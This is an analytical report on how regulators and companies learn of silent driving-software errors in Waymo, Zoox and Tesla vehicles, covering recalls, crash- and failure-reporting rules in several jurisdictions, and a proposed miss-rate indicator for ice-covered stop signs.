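Austin's school district complained early on that the corrections were not working. According to the trade site The Robot Report, the district wrote in a letter that five of the passes came after Waymo had assured it that updates were out. Some of those five may date from the weeks when only part of the fleet had the correction. A district employee told CBS News (*Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*) that a 20th citation came after Waymo said it had finished the repair. In Atlanta, the count had risen from six to nine when Education Week (2026) asked in January.

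NHTSA announced on November 9, 2026, that it had opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether a recall had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had fully deployed the correction.

That does not prove the correction failed, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. Suppose there were 20 passes in the two months before the fix and 30 in the seven school months after it (both figures are invented). Then 60% of the passes came after the fix, yet the monthly number fell from 10 to about 4. If the fleet was also driving more miles, the rate per mile fell further. Waymo still could not claim to have eliminated the problem, though some of the later passes may have had other causes, as the one on January 12 did.

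NHTSA withheld the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that summarizes the filing. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is weaker evidence than a count of passes from Waymo's own recordings would be, because schools are closed for part of that period and a car is cited only if a camera or an officer catches it.

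### Zoox and 62 lane crossings

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, found most of its known lane-crossing errors by searching for them. On August 26, 2025, one of its robotaxis made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposite lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox then monitored its field data for similar events until December 5. It found 62 cases, about one every day and a half, in which a vehicle had crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near an intersection, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). None led to a collision.

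Once engineers had the first example, finding the others was probably simple, because the car's position and a map of the lanes are enough to find every time it crossed a line. Deciding which crossings were unnecessary takes more judgment, since a car may need to cross a line to get around a parked truck, for example.

Zoox found several causes. Some vehicles mislabeled others as double-parked, and presumably drove around cars that were only waiting in traffic. In this type of perception error, the software detects an object but gives it the wrong label. Other crossings resulted from planning errors, either sudden changes of route or clumsy attempts to avoid blocking an intersection. A first update on November 7 addressed only some of the events. Zoox installed a second update on December 19 and filed the recall of 332 vehicles three days later.

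The affected software had been on public roads since March 13, but the filing gives no count of crossings for the five months before the first event. Either the crossings were rarer then or nobody was looking for them. If Zoox still has recordings from those months, the same search could show which.

A similar search could find more misses at iced stop signs, but engineers would need a first case to prompt it. In Zoox's first case, the robotaxi stopped in front of an oncoming lane, where it would have been hard to overlook, whereas the car in the running example drives on past the sign.

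### Waymo and closed freeways

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the closest cases in these records to a missed sign. On Phoenix freeways, one Waymo car on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19 did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. It is unclear from the filing whether the detector missed the signs or the software failed to interpret them after they were detected.

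Waymo's safety committee began to review the events on April 20, one day after the five incidents. It restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo attributes these later incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. The first cause would be a planning error and the second a perception error, but Waymo doesn't say how many incidents involved each.

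Such an event is hard to overlook. Elliot Slade, a passenger whose car drove through a construction zone in May, told CBS News that it sped up with police in the distance. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* also describes police pursuing the car before it left the freeway. Construction crews and police are often present at a lane closure, but an empty country intersection on an icy morning has no one to notice a missed stop sign.

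The 13 events happened on three days, so they may represent only a few different situations. Likewise, if a fleet reported 40 missed signs from one icy morning, engineers who fixed the software for those 40 would still know little about how it handles frost or wet snow.

Waymo decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 systems and resumed freeway driving on June 25. The new software recognized construction zones better and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also made operational changes to identify planned construction in advance, which should help in the same way that a map entry for a stop sign helps when ice covers the sign.

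The problem came back in the fall, and Waymo filed another recall (26E086) on November 19. The recall lists eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to the summary in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. None caused a collision. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on a correction when it filed.

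On November 11, before the correction, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited two recent incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Three cars had entered a construction closure on one freeway, and on another a car had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets too.

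The count begins on October 1, about 14 weeks after freeway driving resumed. It is unclear from the summaries whether the cars entered no closed lanes during those weeks or Waymo only started counting in October. If there were no incidents, those weeks gave little assurance about the weeks that followed, as Littlewood and Strigini would have predicted. The summaries also don't give the causes of the 11 incidents, so it is unknown how many were missed detections.

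### An error that only a crash revealed

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, this one after a collision. On May 8, 2026, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when a police officer directing traffic signaled it to. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

The car had detected the officer's instruction but acted as though it no longer applied once the officer was out of view. Some production cars avoid a similar mistake with stop signs by keeping a sign in memory until they have passed it. The car likewise needed to treat the officer's signal as in force until the officer changed it. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on November 6, about six months after the crash.

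If no vehicle had been behind the obstruction, the car would have crossed without a collision. The officer might have reported it or been too busy to. The public record contains no earlier cases of this kind, which could mean that there were none or that nobody noticed them.

A car can also detect a hazard and respond wrongly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that detected a flooded lane on faster roads and slowed but did not stop. This is again a planning error, which a better detector would not have prevented.

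### Tesla's missing warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a level 2 system, which means a human driver has to supervise it. It relies only on cameras. When Tesla stopped using radar in mid-2021, it added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor. This software is a form of runtime monitor, and the investigation is about its failure.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. By the time it closed the evaluation on March 18, 2026, it had listed nine crashes, one of them fatal. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash.

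Tesla's files showed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. FSD gave no timely warning, but these failures were not silent, because a crash revealed them. Glare can defeat both the detector and the monitor if they depend on the same camera image, so it is a likely source of common-cause failure.

Tesla has since developed an update to the monitor, starting on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

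The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labeling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Crashes are the easiest failures to notice, so a company that has trouble finding all of its crashes in its own data will have far more trouble finding a missed stop sign that didn't lead to a crash.

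NHTSA has moved the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), the more detailed stage of a defect investigation. On July 2, 2026, it sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by August 12. At that point, the agency had not concluded that the cars had a defect.

In some of its questions, NHTSA asks Tesla for figures that outsiders lack: how often two versions of the monitor correctly detected poor visibility, missed it or raised a false alarm. It also asks which changes Tesla made after April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more misses. An earlier section raised the suspicion that developers in general make this trade-off. Tesla's answer could provide the first real evidence, though companies can ask NHTSA to keep such answers confidential.

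A 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver may not notice this alert, in which case the failure is effectively silent even though the monitor detected it.

EA26002 would not cover a stop sign covered in ice. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as airborne obstructions or light sources that the car cannot clear away, and there are none on a clear morning after freezing rain. Even a perfect monitor for glare and fog would correctly report good visibility.

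### FSD and traffic violations

NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2025 into traffic violations by cars using FSD, mainly running red lights and driving in the wrong lane or direction. A car that runs a red light may have missed the light, misread its color, or detected everything correctly but planned to go anyway. Investigators need the car's object list and planned path to tell which happened.

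In the clearest documented case of FSD failing to stop at stop signs, the behavior was deliberate. In February 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because their software could roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour when it detected no traffic nearby. The software had to recognize the intersection as a stop to do this. No recall or investigation described here documents a car that missed a stop sign because ice or snow covered it.

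### What a driver's takeover reveals

When a supervised car misses a stop sign and its driver brakes, the recorded takeover can lead an engineer to the error. As an invented example, suppose supervised cars miss the iced sign 1,000 times in a winter. In 600 of those cases the driver knows the intersection, and brakes 95% of the time. In the other 400 the driver doesn't know it, and brakes 10% of the time. The cars then record 610 takeovers at the same spot, which should be enough for someone to notice.

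A takeover can also hide a missed sign. At 30 miles per hour on a wet road, the car needs about 51 meters to stop. A careful driver may brake at 70 meters, before the software would have had to. The recording then shows a driver slowing for a stop sign, and nothing proves that the car would have run it. Regular drivers may even switch the system off before an intersection where it has failed them. After a few weeks, the fleet has no record of FSD approaching that sign, and the intersection looks trouble-free.

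Engineers can recover some of this information. The cameras keep recording after the driver brakes, so a copy of the detector can process the rest of the approach. If the detector never reports the sign, it missed the sign, even though the driver stopped the car. Braking slows the car but doesn't change the sign or the ice. Planning errors are harder to check this way. In the school-bus cases, for example, the detector's output would have looked normal, and engineers would need a simulation to find out whether the car would have driven on.

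A program can search for recordings of missed stop signs by selecting takeovers that end with a full stop at an intersection where the object list has no stop sign and no traffic ahead.

Successful takeovers make the software look safer in crash statistics. In its Tesla investigation, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before the crash began, which includes crashes in which the driver took over at the last moment. But if the driver takes over and avoids the crash, the software's error isn't counted. A fleet with a poor detector could therefore have few crashes because its drivers are attentive.

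Drivers are also less likely to take over if they think the car can handle the conditions. NHTSA asked Tesla whether several of its public statements were accurate, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to watch for snow-covered signs.

A remote assistant can provide this kind of evidence only when a robotaxi requests help, and missing a sign does not trigger a request.

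### Counts without exposures

These errors are on record because somebody noticed them. School buses carry cameras, police patrol freeways, and a robotaxi parked across a lane attracts attention. Unnoticed errors are missing from the record, however common they are, so these cases are not evidence that planning errors are more frequent than missed detections. Planning errors may only be easier to find, because the car's own data contain the object that it responded to wrongly.

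The records also mostly lack a count of exposures, the number of times the car was in a situation where the error could have happened. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in the fall of 2025, or roughly 14 million miles between the first and last of the 12 citations. Two invented encounter rates show why the missing count matters. The citations amount to 1 in about 240 encounters if the cars met a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles, but 1 in about 2,400 if they met one every 500 miles, so the estimate of how well the cars handled school buses changes by a factor of ten.

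The same gap prevents a comparison with human drivers. Austin's school district recorded thousands of stop-arm violations in the same school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine. But far more human drivers than Waymo cars pass school buses in Austin every day, so the totals can't be used to tell which is more likely to stop.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and how Waymo had first learned of each incident. The second answer would be especially useful because the cameras on the buses record passes independently of the cars. For example, if Waymo's monitoring had already flagged 15 of the 20 passes that Austin counted, its detection rate for such passes would be about 75%. Outsiders could then estimate how many passes it missed in places where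 the buses have no cameras.

The table below gives the time from the first known event to the recall decision, or to the filing if the decision date is not public. The actual delays may be longer, because earlier events may be unknown.

| Case | Who noticed | Known events | Time to recall | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Waymo's monitoring, a media report, school districts | 20 in Austin and 6 in Atlanta by December 5 | 71 days | Planning, by Waymo's account |
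| Waymo, school bus on January 12, 2026 | Austin's school district, with video from the scene | 1 | No separate recall | Wrong answer from a remote assistant |
| Zoox, lane crossings, 2025 | Zoox, in its field data | 62 | 112 days | Mixed: wrong labels, routing and planning |
| Waymo, freeway construction, spring 2026 | Waymo, and in at least one case a passenger and police | 13 | 58 days | Mixed: signs or zones not recognized, and planning |
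| Waymo, closed lanes, fall 2026 | Waymo and California's regulator; first observer not public | 11 | At most 49 days | Not public |
| Waymo, officer's hand signals, 2026 | Revealed by a crash | 1 | 195 days | Instruction dropped when the officer was hidden |
| Tesla, reduced visibility | Revealed by crashes | 9 | No recall as of July 2026 | Missed detections and missing or late warnings |

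## Official records: which errors regulators hear about

Most of the cases above became public through recall filings, investigations and news reports. Companies also have to send regulators routine reports, and a long series of those could reveal a weakness that no single case does. But every reporting duty applies only after a specific trigger, and most triggers require a collision or a witness. The car in the running example crosses the empty main road without either, so most reporting duties would not cover its error.

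### Crash reports to the federal government

The main federal source is an order that has required crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs until April 2028. It covers crashes in which a level 2 to 5 system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

The order defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property, if the impact causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. A car can be involved without touching anything if its driving contributed to the impact. For example, if a van on the main road swerves around the automated car and hits a fence, the company has to report the crash once it learns of it. The company doesn't have to report the event if the van's driver brakes in time to avoid an impact.

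Companies have five calendar days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to a hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. At levels 3 to 5, the same deadline applies if a vehicle is towed. The original order allowed one day for the most serious crashes, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021). Lesser crashes at levels 3 to 5 go into a monthly report, mainly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Level 2 crashes don't require a monthly report. If a supervised level 2 car ran the iced sign and dented the van, its manufacturer would therefore not have to tell NHTSA unless an airbag went off or someone went to a hospital.

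NHTSA publishes most of each report, but companies can ask it to keep confidential the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of what happened. Without this information, it is hard for outsiders to tell after a crash at an iced stop sign whether the car missed the sign, whether it was supposed to be driving in ice, and whether a later version fixed the problem.

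Crash reports sometimes reveal a weakness in perception. Four of them prompted NHTSA to open its investigation of Tesla's driving software in poor visibility. But at one crash per 1,000 misses, vehicles would miss about 4,000 iced stop signs before the agency received four reports.

### The duty to report defects

A manufacturer that determines that its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days, even if no crash has occurred, and NHTSA publishes the filing. Waymo and Zoox filed several of the recalls described earlier when no collision had occurred.

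The five days start when the company makes its determination, so they never start for a weakness nobody there has noticed. A company that knows of a few missed signs might also conclude that they don't amount to an unreasonable risk. NHTSA says it also considers information about non-crash incidents and may open a defect investigation because of it, but somebody has to supply that information. Large manufacturers also send the agency early-warning data, such as injury claims and consumer complaints, which come from people who noticed something wrong.

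### What California stopped counting

California used to require companies testing autonomous cars there to report disengagements, which California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes as any deactivation of the autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. If a test driver had recognized the iced stop sign and taken over, the takeover would have appeared in the state's data.

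The department dropped these reports in new rules adopted on April 28, 2026, because it thought they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies had pushed for the change, but the reasoning is sound, if incomplete. A company with cautious test drivers could report more disengagements than one with careless drivers, even if its software was just as good.

The replacement is a report of system failures. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines such a failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving "on a sustained basis". The definition includes degraded or inhibited performance. A company has to report the failure if a test driver took over in response.

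It is unclear whether the iced sign qualifies. Nothing malfunctioned in the ISO 21448 sense, and the lapse lasted only seconds. One company might report the takeover as degraded performance, while another might omit it as a limit of a working system, and both readings seem defensible. California may therefore have stopped collecting reports of this error when a human catches it.

Other details of the rule are better suited to finding silent failures. Companies must report every system failure, whatever outcome a simulation predicts, so they can't omit one because the main road was empty. Each report gives a cause, the time and the coordinates to four decimal places (about 11 meters), which is enough to identify the intersection and look up the weather.

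The new reports became due 120 days after the rules took effect, or in late August 2026 if the count began at adoption. In that case, the winter of 2026–27 is the first they cover. KUNR's *Self-driving cars test in Truckee snow as officials cite lack of notification* (2026) reports that Waymo was testing in the snowy Sierra Nevada in April 2026 with a safety driver behind the wheel. Takeovers from that trip came too early for the new reports to include.

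### What California counts now

The same package of rules created several other reports. The rules for cars in regular service are in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Report | Trigger | Which vehicles | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver, or the user of a level 3 car, takes over because of a malfunction | Test cars with a driver; level 3 cars in service | Monthly in testing, quarterly in service |
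| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 meters per second, at more than 5 meters per second squared for half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Test cars | Monthly |
| Immobilization | A driverless car gets stuck and a person has to intervene | Driverless cars | Monthly in testing, quarterly in service |
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer observes a traffic violation | All | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer asks for priority |
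| Crash | Same as the federal order | All | Same as the federal order |

A robotaxi in regular service has no user who could take over, so the system-failure report doesn't apply to it. Unless it hits something or gets stuck, the state learns about its errors mainly from police officers. Level 3 cars have a user who could take over, but if the car is privately owned, the company may leave the date, time and location out of the report. Without those details, an analyst couldn't connect the report with an ice storm.

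A late detection makes a car brake sharply, but on a slippery road the braking is too weak to trigger a hard-braking report. The threshold is 5 meters per second squared, which the tires can reach only if the friction value is above roughly 0.5. The stopping-distance formula used earlier implies a deceleration of about 2.4 meters per second squared on wet asphalt and 1.0 on ice. A car that detects the iced sign late and slides through the intersection with its brakes fully on would therefore not have to appear in the data.

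The report also includes the object that made the car brake, and one possible answer is "no recognized object". The state's data therefore has a category for needless braking but none for missed signs. Developers already hear more about false alarms than about misses, and this rule adds slightly to the imbalance.

Police have been able to issue notices of noncompliance since July 1, 2026. An officer would have to be watching a quiet intersection on an icy morning, and know that the white plate is a stop sign, to issue one at the iced sign. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* quotes Koopman, the safety engineer, as saying that even a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company. He said that keeping score may be motivation enough, and that what happens afterwards is what matters.

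A credible report from the public is enough for the California DMV to start asking questions, so a passenger's video of a missed stop sign could prompt it to act. The DMV can request camera footage that shows which objects the software was tracking, which would reveal whether the stop sign was among them. It can also ask the company to identify all incidents of the same type, so a single observed miss could force a search like the one Zoox made for lane crossings.

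Companies must store the sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision and keep it for three years. But if a car misses a stop sign without causing a collision, it may overwrite the recording before anybody asks about the error.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles can act before a collision happens. It barred Waymo from freeways after incidents in construction zones that, according to the company, involved no injuries or collisions (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). The department can also restrict driving in particular weather, so it could keep a fleet off the road after freezing rain if it knew that the cars were missing ice-covered stop signs.

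### Rules in the UK, the EU and the UN

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts more emphasis on how a car drives. Anything an automated vehicle does that would be an offense if a person were driving counts as a traffic infraction, even without a collision. The Act also requires the government to monitor whether authorized vehicles meet its safety principles and to publish its conclusions every year. Those principles refer to the standard of careful and competent human drivers. A company that withholds safety information or gives false information can be committing a crime.

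Most of the practical details, including what companies must report and how quickly, depend on further regulations. The government says it aims to put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027. As of late 2026, the Act therefore defines reportable errors better than the American order does, but provides no routine record of them.

In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities, including some without a collision. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, where cars rarely encounter stop signs. It has manufacturers report critical incidents to the approval authority, such as collisions and "potential safety-relevant gaps". A known inability to recognize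 iced signs would fit that phrase. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation on automated driving that includes monitoring in service.

The European and UN reporting duties could cover a miss that harmed nobody, but only if the manufacturer has found it. The reports go to authorities, not directly to the public, so outsiders would have trouble learning how many such misses manufacturers find.

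### A stated limit for missed signs

All these duties begin with an event that somebody has noticed. Under UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for the safety of autonomous products, a company instead begins with a claim about the car and keeps testing it. The company writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicle is acceptably safe. It then attaches safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits, to the claims in that argument. If a measurement exceeds its limit, the claim is wrong as it stands, and the company has to correct the argument or the car even if nobody has been hurt.

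Koopman, who led the drafting of the standard, argues for indicators on the grounds that every safety case contains some false assumptions when a car goes into service. Crashes reveal them late and one at a time. Unlike a fleet's crash rate, an indicator tests an assumption directly, and a breach shows which part of the argument failed.

California now requires companies to describe a safety case before they can put cars into service. The DMV chose not to prescribe a standard, and it asks companies to explain how the evidence supports the case rather than submit all the evidence. A company can apparently get a permit without stating how many missed signs it would tolerate.

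The mileage requirement doesn't fill this gap. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), makers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one. A car that approaches one stop sign per mile and misses 1 in 10,000 would miss about five in 50,000 miles, almost certainly without a crash.

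An indicator for stop signs needs four things.

The denominator for the rate of missed stop signs is the number of times a car in automated mode approached a standing stop sign that applied to its lane. California collects miles driven, which are a poor substitute because a fleet can add freeway miles without passing any stop signs.

The numerator is the number of those approaches on which the object list still contained no stop sign when the car reached its stopping distance, calculated for its speed and the road surface. A miss counts even if the car stopped behind another car or the driver braked. If a stored map supplied the sign, the company still counts the detector's miss and records separately whether the car stopped. For software without an object list, the company could count approaches on which the car had not begun to slow in time.

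The record of where stop signs are has to be independent of what the detector reported that day. The company could combine the county's sign inventory with the fleet's detections in mild weather, and have reviewers confirm from pictures that the post was still there. The reviewers would check a random sample of approaches, including ones that set off no alarm.

The weather groups keep a rare condition from disappearing in the average. The limits in this table are invented, and the last column follows from the rule of three:

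| Weather | Tolerable miss rate | Approaches to check, if reviewers find no miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dry and above freezing | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Rain or fog | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Falling snow | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Ice or snow left on signs | 1 in 200 | 600 |

The last group should begin with freezing rain or wet snow and end only after several hours above freezing.

Suppose reviewers check 600 approaches in that group. If they find no misses, the company can be 95% confident that it is within its limit of 1 in 200. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, they would find three misses on average, and seven or more only about 3% of the time, so seven misses are good evidence of a breach. If they find one to six, the company has to check more approaches to determine whether it is within the limit.

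Suppose that ice makes the detector miss 3 signs in 100, as in an earlier example. The reviewers would find about 18 misses, clearly a breach. A single limit for all weather might never reveal that breach. If icy approaches make up 0.5% of the total, those misses add only 1.5 per 10,000 to the overall rate, and a company could easily stay within an overall limit of 1 in 2,000.

After a breach, the company could stop driving in those conditions, add the signs to its map or retrain the detector, and then measure again. It could also decide the limit was too strict, but it would have to defend the new one. At one crash per 1,000 misses, a limit of 1 miss in 200 already allows a crash every 200,000 icy approaches. Some regulators would find that too many, but they can dispute a limit only if the company has stated one.

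### Comparing companies and protecting secrets

One objection to wider reporting is that the counts wouldn't be comparable, because companies drive in different places and interpret the definitions differently. NHTSA says that companies reporting under earlier versions of its order sometimes labeled a level 2 system as a higher level, or the reverse, and that it is still working with them to correct this. An indicator for missed signs leaves more room for interpretation than the level of automation does.

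This is a good reason not to rank companies by their counts, but a weaker reason not to collect the counts, because a regulator can still compare a company's results with its stated limit and with its results from the year before. Grouping the counts by weather also helps, since a fleet in Phoenix would have an almost empty row for icy signs. To compare companies directly, a regulator could have them all drive past the same deliberately iced signs.

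Companies also worry about trade secrets. NHTSA rejects most trade-secret claims for crash reports because much of the same information is available from police and public databases. That reasoning doesn't apply to a missed sign nobody saw, because there is no police report. California lets companies submit a redacted copy, for possible public release, along with the full report.

A miss rate reveals very little about how a detector works. The number of approaches is more sensitive, because competitors could use a count by place and weather to learn where a fleet is driving and how fast it is expanding. A regulator could receive the full figures and publish only the rates, with a rough range for the sample size. Readers would still learn whether a company had met its own limit.

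### Whether reporting discourages searching

The objection that more reporting may lead companies to search less is harder to answer. Most reporting duties begin when a company learns of an event. Zoox's recall filing, for example, lists 62 lane crossings because Zoox looked for them. A company that reviews 600 icy approaches to stop signs and finds 18 misses has to consider a recall and may face bad publicity, while a competitor that reviews none has nothing to report.

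Requiring companies to report how many approaches they checked, as well as what they found, would remove part of this advantage. The second company's entry would then read "0 misses in 0 approaches". A company could still search badly on purpose, so a regulator would need to test the search occasionally with known misses.

Another approach, used in aviation, is to protect people who report mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Pilots and air traffic controllers describe their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. If someone broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. The system depends on people knowing that they made a mistake. An automated car that misses a sign doesn't detect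 the error, so a similar system would mainly help with errors that test drivers or remote assistants notice.

Routine flight-data monitoring is a closer model for detecting a missed stop sign. Many airlines analyze recorded data from ordinary flights to find when a plane went outside set limits, such as by approaching too fast or too steeply, even if the landing was uneventful. In approved American programs, the FAA generally doesn't use the data to punish airlines or crews, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Nobody on board has to notice the error, because software can compare the recording with the runway's known location and a known safe speed. A car company could similarly compare its driving records with an inventory of stop signs.

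The comparison with airlines is limited because robotaxi companies compete on their driving software, whereas an airline that shares a finding about a difficult landing approach reveals little that its competitors could use. A company protected from penalties should also still have to fix the problem. If its monitoring showed that its cars regularly miss iced signs, a regulator could agree not to fine the company for the misses it had found and still require a recall.
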